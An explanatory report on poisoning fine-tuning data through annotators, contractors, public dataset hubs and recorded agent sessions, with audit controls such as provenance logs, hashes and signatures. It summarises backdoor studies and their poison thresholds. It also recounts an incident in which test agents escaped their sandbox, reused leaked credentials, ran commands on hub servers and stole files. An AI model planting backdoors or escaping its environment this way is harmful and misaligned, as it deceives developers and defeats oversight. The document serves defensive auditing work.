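# Poisoned fine-tuning data from contractors and public dataset hubs, and how to audit for it

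## What fine-tuning data is and how it can be poisoned

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. After pre-training, the model continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on prompts paired with the responses the model should give. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of these examples so that the developer unknowingly trains the model to behave as the attacker wants.

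In fine-tuning data, an example is one prompt with its response. An ordinary example might pair the prompt "Put this in plain English: the tenant shall remit payment on or before the first day of each calendar month" with the response "Rent is due by the first of each month." The response is called the label, a term from older classifiers, whose labels were categories such as "positive" or "spam". In SFT, a label can be pages of reasoning or code.

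Training works on the label one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a prompt x and a label with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make this number smaller, which makes the label more probable whenever a similar prompt comes in. The prompt usually adds nothing to the loss. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, masked out user turns, system messages and tool output, so that 27.0 billion of their 44.5 billion tokens counted. An attacker therefore has two things to work with: what the labels contain, and which prompts they sit beside.

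### Why one dataset has so many authors

Developers want fine-tuning data that covers many kinds of tasks, and hardly any single supplier can provide it. Chang and colleagues argue that the later stages of training go best when supervised fine-tuning has already covered chat, mathematics, science, coding and tool use in consistent formats. Their own mixture has 9,014,929 examples from 17 public datasets, which they used as released, with no new human annotation. Many of the 17 are merges of other datasets. One draws on five earlier collections and contains responses written by three different models; another derives from conversations collected from a public sharing site. Amazon's preparation of the data included a "decontamination" step, which removed questions that overlap with benchmark tests but did not search for poisoned examples.

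Other recent mixtures are similar. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes about 3.16 million examples for a small on-device model, most of them from open-source datasets, with synthetic examples added to fill gaps. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) filtered two large public collections and merged them into a third, and notes that open data of this kind rarely has detailed quality annotations on individual examples. Anyone who downloads the merged collection gets whatever the filtering kept from the first two. Hugging Face, the best-known public hub, hosts more than 100,000 datasets, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025).

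The other source is paid labour. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of its Claude 4 training data, which lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all get training data from part-time experts, whom the San Francisco company Mercor recruits by the tens of thousands. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows one recruit through a Mercor project. Several hundred people wrote sample prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them, and other workers later reviewed the results. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training. Mercor knew a good deal about her from a background check and monitoring software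 on her computer, but the buyer may not receive all of that information with the data.

Suppose a developer has assembled 100,000 examples, downloading 60,000 from public hubs and buying 40,000 from a contractor whose 100 annotators wrote 400 each. A single dishonest annotator would control 0.4% of the data, and a dishonest uploader might control far more. Real mixtures of this size exist. *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes one built from 42,239 shared chatbot conversations and part of a public mixture of 939,344 examples, which was itself merged from many sources.

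### The terms of an attack

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Triggers in the literature range from a nonsense string to a writing style or a whole subject of conversation. Papers use terms inconsistently, which can mislead anyone comparing results. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models and found "stealthiness" used both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small share of the data. Even "poisoning" sometimes covers an attacker who runs the training and hands over a finished model, which is a different problem from receiving poisoned examples.

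Five measures recur in evaluations of attacks and checks. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 examples in the mixture are poisoned, that a screening tool has checked every example, and that someone has separately trained a model on the unscreened data and tested it on 200 prompts.

| Measure | Meaning | In the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poison count | Absolute number of poisoned examples | 100 |
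| Poison rate | Poisoned examples as a share of the whole dataset | 100 of 100,000, or 0.1% |
| Attack success rate | Share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour | 80 of 200, or 40% |
| Recall | Share of poisoned examples that a check catches | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean examples that a check wrongly flags | 999 of 99,900, or 1% |

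A backdoor's attack success rate has to be measured on test prompts that contain the trigger, because the rate would look like zero on any others.

The tool in the table is awkward to use in practice. It flags 1,089 examples, of which 90 are poisoned, so a reviewer has to check about eleven clean examples for each poisoned one. It also misses ten poisoned examples, which stay in the data. The poison rate can mislead too. The same 100 poisoned examples would make up about 0.001% of Amazon's nine-million-example mixture, which looks negligible, but later experiments suggest that the number of examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as datasets grow.

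### What an attacker may be after

Most of the research concerns attackers who want to plant a triggered backdoor. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) sets out the usual assumptions: a third party contributes a limited number of examples to an SFT pipeline, has no access to the model, and wants it to behave normally on every input without the trigger. This normal behaviour hides the backdoor. Standard benchmarks do not contain the trigger, so a developer who runs them will see normal scores.

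Some attackers would rather shift the model's attitudes in general, without a cue. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses were enough to bias a model, even on questions that the poisoned examples did not cover. Anyone who asks the model about politics can observe this change, but the poisoned examples are harder to identify because each slanted answer may be an opinion that an honest annotator could have written.

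The third aim is to remove safety behaviour, above all refusing dangerous requests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, uses the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for removing refusals by further training, and lists it among attacks by people who can modify the model themselves. A supplier of SFT data cannot modify the model directly, but could try to get the same result through the developer's own training run. Ordinary refusal tests should reveal a general loss of safety behaviour, provided that someone repeats them after fine-tuning instead of relying on the earlier scores.

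The aims can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a backdoor whose trigger makes the model give harmful answers of every kind, and a model with this backdoor would pass the refusal tests too.

### The first attacks on instruction data

Research on poisoning predates chatbots, and the early work mostly concerned image classifiers and single-task models. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, extended it to models that learn many tasks at once from written instructions. They asked whether poisoning the training data for a few tasks would also affect the model on tasks whose data the attacker had not touched.

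In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Each dataset was for judging whether a text was positive or negative, or toxic or harmless. They put poisoned examples into five of the ten, using a name as the trigger, to make the model treat any text containing that name as favourable. They then tested the models on negative texts from thirteen tasks not used in training. With 100 poisoned examples carrying false labels, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of the test texts that contained the name. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

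Wan and colleagues repeated the attack with "clean-label" examples, whose labels a human reader would accept as correct. The misclassification rate was lower, but still reached 55.6% with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400. This result is more worrying for an auditor because a reviewer who checks each example for a wrong answer would find nothing. Relabelling may not help either, since an honest annotator would supply the same label again.

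A second experiment tried to break the model's output on any task, and the attack was much more effective when the poison was spread across more tasks. Putting all 756 poisoned examples in two of the 756 training tasks lowered scores on triggered inputs by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that a clean model lost on the same inputs. Dividing the same number of examples among 36 tasks lowered scores by between 42.9 and 46.0 points. A merged dataset with many contributors makes it easy to spread poison this way.

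The figure of 100 poisoned examples is widely cited, usually without the size of the training set. In the original experiment, 100 examples were about 2% of the training data, and the models went over that data ten times. In the invented mixture of 100,000 examples, 2% would be 2,000 examples, the full output of five annotators. The result on its own does not establish that 100 examples would do the same damage in a set that large.

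Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe two kinds of attacker: someone who releases a poisoned dataset and promotes it until a developer adopts it, and someone who sells annotation services. Both are plausible because collecting data is expensive and developers take it from third parties to save money.

Their trigger was a topic, so an innocent user could set it off by asking about that subject. They concede that this is strictly "targeted poisoning" and only loosely a "backdoor". They mixed slanted answers about one politician into a public set of 52,000 examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it. With 26 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers about the politician rose from 0% to 26%. With 52, a poison rate of 0.1%, it reached 40%, and ten times as many raised it only to 44.5%.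 Answers to general prompts stayed about as good as before. In the invented mixture, one annotator could write 52 such examples and still submit 348 honest ones.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour they want, even within one study. Yan and colleagues had more trouble making the model insert a harmless line into the Python code it wrote. That attack began to work only at a poison rate of 0.5%, or about 260 examples. They suspected that the model struggled to learn a pattern that was unrelated to the request and could appear anywhere in the answer.

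Yan and colleagues also tried a defence, asking ChatGPT to grade every example for quality and dropping the low scorers. This removed most of the poison in most settings, since slanted answers tend to be slightly worse. It worked less well in three of the six sentiment attacks. In those three, the poisoned model's answers had lost a point or less on a ten-point quality scale, compared with 2.0 and 2.6 points in the two attacks that harmed quality most. The grader seems to have been catching clumsily written poison, so it would presumably catch less from a more careful attacker. People may do no better, since Yan and colleagues found the bias in the model's answers hard to identify without consulting other sources.

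### The auditor's position

Someone now has to decide whether the 100,000 examples may go into training. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person about 1,670 hours, or some ten months of full-time work, and the clean-label results suggest that even a patient reader could miss the poison. The developer may not know who wrote the 60,000 examples from the hubs, how many merges they went through, or whether the files are still the ones that other people examined. The 100 people who wrote the contractor's 40,000 examples know what they wrote, but reviewers and managers could have changed it afterwards, and the delivery may not record who wrote or changed each example. The auditor has to decide what to check before training without knowing the attacker's aim or whether there is a trigger, and there may well be no poison in the data.

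## Finding out who can alter the data, and recording where each example came from

Many people may handle an example before it is used in training, and an auditor needs to know who could have changed it. An example's provenance is the record of who made it, when, and what others have done to it since. Provenance rarely exposes poison by itself, but it makes poison much easier to deal with once someone discovers it. Suppose the contractor in the invented mixture learns, months after delivery, that one of its 100 annotators was dishonest. If every example carries its author's identifier, the developer can pull out and examine that annotator's 400 examples instead of having to treat all 40,000 as suspect.

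### The annotator's account

Annotators control both the prompt and the response in the examples they write. The contractor's platform can log which account submitted each example and when, but not every account belongs to the person the contractor vetted, so the log doesn't reliably identify who wrote an example.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes online groups where people try to buy and sell accounts for work at large Western annotation companies, including Outlier, which is part of the data company Scale AI. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged the trade, but sellers kept offering "verified" accounts on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. The annotation companies ban reselling, and internal documents show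 that Scale AI has fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

Most buyers of annotator accounts presumably just want the work, since Scale AI has barred people in some countries from its projects. But a poisoner could buy accounts in the same market. Someone who bought five accounts in the invented mixture would control 2,000 examples, and the accounts would appear in the contractor's log as five annotators with ordinary workloads.

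Contractors have also paid for plainly bad work. Futurism, drawing on internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained, describes a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply subject experts to train Google's systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many of them still got paid. The documents describe spam and don't suggest sabotage. But a review process that lets gibberish through is unlikely to stop a clean-label example, whose answer is correct. Model-written submissions also make provenance records misleading, because the annotator's identifier is attached to text from a model that neither the contractor nor the developer chose.

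### The contractor's tools and subcontractors

After an annotator submits an example, reviewers, managers, the platform's engineers and anyone who breaks into their systems may be able to edit or delete it. They can also change the written instructions, so that honest annotators produce slanted labels without knowing it. An edit log that keeps the old and new text would reveal a changed example. To detect changed instructions, the auditor needs a dated copy of every version.

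Scale AI had far looser controls on some of its project material. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes public Google Docs containing clients' confidential information and spreadsheets that listed workers' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Contractors said that anyone with the link could open these documents and, in some cases, edit them. Google Docs keeps a version history, but it does not identify people who edit without signing in. If the list of suspected cheats was editable, an outsider could have removed a name from it, though the article does not describe any tampering.

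Contractors also depend on other people's software. In March 2026, attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to language models, and used it to break into Mercor, which recruits experts for several large AI developers. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* adds that OpenAI continued its current projects while it checked whether anyone had seen its training data. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than four terabytes, which Mercor had not confirmed.

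Both articles are about stolen data. A customer awaiting data from the contractor would also need to know whether the intruders could write to the systems that held it, and for how long. If the contractor cannot tell, the customer has to treat everything those systems held during the intrusion as unverified.

### The hub account

Hugging Face stores each dataset as a repository with a history of commits, or saved changes, and attributes each commit to an account. The dataset's owner can add commits, and so can colleagues with write access to the same organisation. Anyone who obtains one of their access tokens, strings of characters that let a program act for an account, can also add commits that look like the account owner's work.

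Some of these tokens are in public datasets. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search by the company Truffle Security through every public dataset on the hub, 187 million files in all. The search found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Most were for other services, such as databases, cloud storage and email. Only 237, about 0.1%, were Hugging Face tokens with write access, and 70 gave administrator rights over an organisation. The number relevant to poisoning is therefore much smaller than the total, although a single administrator token might give access to many datasets. Another 223 tokens gave full write access to code repositories on GitHub, where some developers keep the scripts that prepare their data.

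AI agents have already exploited this kind of leak. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, the agents escaped their isolated test environment. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared them with other agents. The agents also published a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's processing servers to reveal their own credentials, then ran commands on 41 of those servers.

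The published accounts contain no evidence that the agents altered anyone's training examples. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company's later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, all apparently connected with the test. According to a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents read the internal database behind the dataset server but never wrote to it.

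OpenAI describes agents that wrote to public dataset repositories. They used one dataset to send commands to the captured servers and collect the results, and another to store a stolen archive in five encrypted pieces. Nothing in the account suggests that they were trying to influence a model's training.

All of this comes from the two companies involved. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike validate its key findings, but noze pointed out that no outside party had confirmed Hugging Face's account. The two accounts also differ in places. In noze's summary, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches in its source code, whereas OpenAI describes an agent that modified a private source repository and opened a draft change, which never reached production. Developers who hashed their datasets before 9 July can check them without relying on either company, by downloading the same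 versions again and comparing the hashes.

### Copies and merged datasets

When someone copies a dataset, the copy usually doesn't include the earlier history. Someone who merges several datasets can filter them, rewrite the answers or drop the column that recorded where each example came from, and the new repository may show only a single upload under that person's name. The description page normally lists the sources, but often not which version of each was used.

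Truffle Security's scan showed how widely one item in a dataset can be copied. Someone had pasted code containing a cloud-storage key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and Ayrey found that about 18 mirrors also contained the key. A poisoned conversation in the same collection could have spread just as widely, and deleting it from the original would not have removed it from the copies. The person who pasted the key was not an annotator and had no account on the hub. Anyone who uses a chatbot can add text to a dataset made from its recorded conversations.

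Recording where each example came from matters for counting poisoned examples. Amazon's mixture contains 17 public datasets, many of them merges of other datasets. If two of the 17 draw on the same source, a poisoned example from that source can appear twice. Removing exact duplicates would catch the repeat unless one of the merges had reformatted or reworded the text.

### Recorded agent sessions

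Developers increasingly train agents, which are models that work in steps by calling tools or browsing websites, on recordings of other agents. A strong "teacher" model carries out tasks, the developer records its inputs and actions, and a smaller model learns to imitate the actions. Each step becomes a training example, with the teacher's input as the prompt and its next action as the label. Anyone who runs a website or tool that the teacher uses can therefore influence the training data without an account at the contractor or the hub.

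Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this attack alongside two more familiar ones. In each case the attacker wanted the trained agent to send a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. They ran the tests on a shop's simulated customer-service desk, where the agent works through tools, and on a group of simulated websites.

| Threat model | What the attacker controls | Attack success, customer service | Attack success, websites |
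| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct data poisoning | Some of the recordings | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 poisoned examples (1%) |
| Backdoored base model | The model that the developer starts from | Above 90% after further training on up to 5,000 clean examples | 100% after further training on clean examples |
| Environment poisoning | Pages or tools that the teacher uses | 100% with 200 poisoned examples (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned examples (2.3%) |

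The directly poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data. In the customer-service setting, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced an attack success rate of only 1%, but 100 produced 97%. With 200 poisoned examples, the success rate was 47% for a 3-billion-parameter model and above 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Boisvert and colleagues trained their backdoored base models at poison rates of 25% or 50%, so the backdoors were probably much stronger than one from a few smuggled examples. Even so, a developer who buys clean data cannot assume that training on it will remove a backdoor already in the downloaded model.

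In environment poisoning, the attacker plants text that instructs the teacher to leak information, the teacher obeys, and the recording goes into the training set. In the website setting, the recordings first had to pass two automated checks by other models. At test time, however, the trigger was the same planted instruction, which an agent might obey without any special training. Boisvert and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, the smaller models obeyed it 17% of the time in the customer-service setting and 41% of the time on websites. Fine-tuning on the poisoned recordings therefore made an existing weakness much worse, which is somewhat different from planting a new behaviour behind a harmless cue.

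They also ran four content filters over the training data. No filter caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned recordings, and the one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service examples, because these contained addresses and card numbers. One filter caught 69% of the recordings from poisoned websites with no false positives, but more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would have remained. Boisvert and colleagues consider that enough for an attack, but their own figures leave some doubt. In the direct attack on websites, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect, and success was nearly certain with 454.

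A backdoor could do more damage in an agent that writes and runs code. In a Microsoft post, *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned models could lead such agents to run an attacker's commands. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this on models of 4 and 9 billion parameters in *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the post. Their attacker has much more power than a data supplier, because the attacker runs the whole fine-tuning process, adds a round of reinforcement learning to restore lost coding ability, and publishes the finished model for others to download.

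Even with this control, an attacker needed many poisoned sessions to plant a backdoor that worked on code repositories the model had not seen in training. Syros and colleagues started from about 2,400 clean sessions. With poisoned sessions equal to 10% of the clean ones, or about 240, the attack never succeeded on unseen repositories. At 25%, it succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials, depending on the model and the malicious command, and at 50%, it succeeded in 84% to 95%. On tasks like those in the training data, the success rate was already 86% to 100% at 25%.

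That gap may explain why Boisvert and colleagues needed so few examples, since they tested their customer-service agents in the same simulated shop that had supplied the training tasks. A contractor who provides a small share of a developer's coding sessions might struggle to plant a backdoor that works in other people's repositories, though the evidence for this comes from one design and two small models. Someone who downloads a finished model faces a greater risk, because its publisher can use as much poisoned data as the attack requires.

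Anyone who read the poisoned sessions could also have spotted them easily, because they included written reasoning that explicitly mentioned the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. Auditors should not count on finding such reasoning, though, because Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

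### Whether anyone has poisoned a production model this way

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a production model through contractor data. The spammers wanted to be paid, the attackers at Mercor apparently wanted data to steal, and OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes the feasibility of this route as less well studied. Most experiments start with the poison already in the training set and measure its effect, so they don't show how often an outsider could get it past a contractor's staff and the developer's own data preparation.

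The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance. Banerjee, writing for the research institute IAPS, notes that poisoned training examples may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. A developer who found a backdoor might also prefer not to announce it.

### Versions, hashes and signatures

The simplest control is to pin the dataset to a specific version. A dataset's name on a hub refers to whatever the repository currently contains, so a training script that loads the dataset by name may fetch different files next month. Specifying a commit avoids this, and keeping a private copy also protects the developer if the owner deletes the repository.

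A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, lets the developer check that the files have not changed since the audit. Changing one character of a file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. The developer records the hash when the auditor examines the data, then computes it again just before training. If the supplier also publishes a hash, it should reach the developer by a separate route, because an intruder who can replace the file on a server can probably replace the hash beside it.

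The July incident shows why names are not enough. OpenAI found that agents had made its internal software store save their package under a trusted package's name. Requests for that name could then have returned the agents' package, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Checking the package against the original's hash would have exposed the swap.

Hashing each example separately helps with merged data. If the developer of the hypothetical mixture later hears that a public dataset contained poison, comparing hashes will find every exact copy of that dataset's examples among the 100,000, whichever merge they came through. Even a removed space prevents a match, so it is best to compute the hashes before any reformatting.

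A digital signature links a file's hash to its signer. The contractor signs the hash with a private key that nobody else should have, and the developer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but it doesn't show that the examples are sound. If one annotator had slipped 52 slanted answers into the delivery, the contractor would have signed them with the rest, and the signature would still be valid.

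Someone other than the key's owner may have signed the data. During the July intrusion, agents obtained signing material from Hugging Face, used it to forge an access token, and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file with that token. A thief with a contractor's signing key could similarly put a valid signature on an altered dataset.

### Records that only the supplier can keep

Hashes and signatures protect a file only after someone has made it. To learn what happened to the data before then, the developer depends on records kept by the contractor, whoever merged the data, or whoever collected the agent sessions.

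| Entry point | Record to ask for | What the record can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator | A stable identifier for each example's author, the time of submission, and any use of a model to write it | One person working through several accounts |
| Contractor's staff and tools | A log of every edit with the old and new text, dated instructions, and a list of subcontractors | Changes by someone who can also edit the log |
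| Hub account | The exact commit, and a hash that the developer has stored | A stolen token used before the developer's first download |
| Merged dataset | The source dataset and version of every example | Rewriting by the person who merged the data |
| Agent session | Every page and tool result as the agent received it, with its address and the time | Planted instructions that a reviewer overlooks |

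The identifiers need not reveal anyone's name. The developer only needs a code that stays the same for each annotator across projects, provided that the contractor can link it to a person if something goes wrong. Reviewers and editors need codes too, or a manager's changes will be attributed to the annotator. The edit log should be append-only, so that people can add entries but not alter old ones, and it should be kept on a system that the people editing the data do not control.

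For agent sessions, a web address alone is a poor record, because the page may have changed since the teacher visited. Boisvert and colleagues also hid their planted text from anyone looking at the page. The auditor therefore needs the raw content that the teacher received, which takes far more storage than a list of addresses.

The developer has to ask for these records in the contract, before work begins, because a contractor that never logged its edits cannot reconstruct them later. The contract can also require the contractor to report breaches within a fixed number of days, get approval for new subcontractors, disclose model-written text, and let the developer inspect how the logs are kept. People who upload datasets to a public hub have no such obligations to the developer, so if the history is missing, the developer must either examine the data more thoroughly or leave it out.

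### What guidance and law ask for

The US taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues recommends that publishers of training data release cryptographic hashes and that downloaders check them. The guidance is voluntary and presents the check as basic protection against swapped files.

*AI Data Security* (2025) goes further, advising organisations to track where data came from in a signed, append-only record, verify hashes during storage and transfer, and use digital signatures for trusted revisions. This guidance, issued jointly by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is also voluntary. It covers data for AI systems in general, so a developer still has to decide how to apply it to a contractor's annotators or a dataset with several layers of merging.

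Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires them to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these obligations until 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 15 does not prescribe hashes, edit logs or any other particular control, or specify how many poisoned examples a developer's checks must be able to catch.

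## Choosing how many poisoned examples to guard against

An auditor cannot guarantee that 100,000 examples contain no poison, so they have to decide how many poisoned examples the training run could tolerate. The largest experiments so far suggest that the number an attacker needs hardly grows with the dataset, so adding clean data may offer little protection. Researchers used to give this number as a percentage of the data. On that assumption, an attack that needed 0.1% would take 100 poisoned examples in the invented mixture, but about 9,000 in Amazon's mixture of nine million.

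### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, began with pre-training. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

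The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. Attacks with 100 documents failed, but 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

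In a smaller set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Poison was somewhat less effective when many poisoned examples shared a batch, the group of examples used for each update of the weights. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison to learn the behavior.

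### Thresholds in fine-tuning

The experiments more relevant to an auditor of SFT data used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker wanted the model to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger and refuse other harmful requests. The training data combined ordinary instruction examples, harmful questions with the trigger paired with harmful answers, and an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger paired with refusals. Only the examples with harmful answers count as poison here. The full datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and each model trained on its dataset once.

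Increasing the dataset a hundredfold made little difference to the attack. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and m the number of poisoned examples in it:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

Working out the curve for a few values shows how weakly it depends on n.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
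| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

These values come from a fitted curve, and the researchers warn that other equations might fit about as well. This curve cannot go above 86%, although a model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of the triggered harmful requests. The general pattern is still informative because it shows that the attack begins to work somewhere around ten examples and is almost at full strength by 50.

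The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5-turbo required more poisoned examples than Llama had, and the researchers could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, that attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success. An attack described in the next section, whose poisoned labels contain only the word "Sure", also has a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples.

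None of this shows that 50 poisoned examples would get past a developer's checks. In the main fine-tuning experiment, the poisoned labels were openly harmful answers that the researchers got by bypassing a model's safeguards. They used a model judge to confirm that each answer was harmful, and a developer who ran a similar judge over the data would presumably catch most of them.

### Order, learning rate and later training

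The attack on Llama was strongest when the poison was spread evenly through the data, as happens when a developer shuffles the examples. Putting all the poison at the start mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After about 100,000 of them, the attack success rate was close to zero. Putting it at the end worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples, but not with 20. Yet 20 at the start did leave some of the backdoor in place, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference. When they lowered the learning rate steadily during training, as many developers do, poison at the end had much less effect.

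The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and it changed the threshold more than the size of the dataset did. For the German backdoor in a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. A lower learning rate therefore gives a developer more room for error, but the model also learns more slowly from the clean examples.

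Further training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the German backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. But auditors usually don't know which behaviour to correct, as these researchers did. General clean training did not remove the heavily planted backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' base models, so it would be risky to tolerate more poison in the hope that later training will remove it.

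### What 50 examples look like as a rate

| Size of dataset | 50 poisoned examples as a share | Relation to the Llama experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 1% | Within the range of sizes |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | Within the range of sizes |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | The largest size |
| 9,014,929 (Amazon's mixture) | 0.00055% | About 90 times the largest size |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues did no fine-tuning on anything near nine million examples. According to the fitted curve, an attacker who wants a 50% success rate needs about 20 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 and about 22 in one of nine million. Their clean data also came from a few fairly uniform sources, whereas Amazon's mixture includes mathematics, code and tool use. The pre-training results make it plausible that the rule still holds for millions of examples, but they concern a different stage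 of training and a cruder backdoor.

Even so, a percentage is a poor acceptance standard. A limit of 0.1% would permit five poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000, which would probably do little. It would permit 100 in the invented mixture, enough for a nearly complete backdoor of the kind Souly and colleagues planted in Llama, and about 9,000 in Amazon's mixture.

### Harm that does depend on the share

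Some kinds of damage do shrink as a developer adds clean data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pre-training text at random, with no trigger or target behaviour, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poison rate, so doubling the clean text would reduce the damage from a fixed amount of corrupted text. The same seems true of some attacks that shift a model's attitudes without a trigger. For example, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that its attack, covered later, gets weaker when the developer mixes in enough trusted clean data.

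Results are harder to interpret for "emergent misalignment", the tendency of models trained on narrowly bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, always 6,000 in total. Broad misalignment appeared once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were incorrect. Because the total never changed, 25% always meant 1,500 examples, so the results don't show whether the threshold depends on the percentage or the number of incorrect examples.

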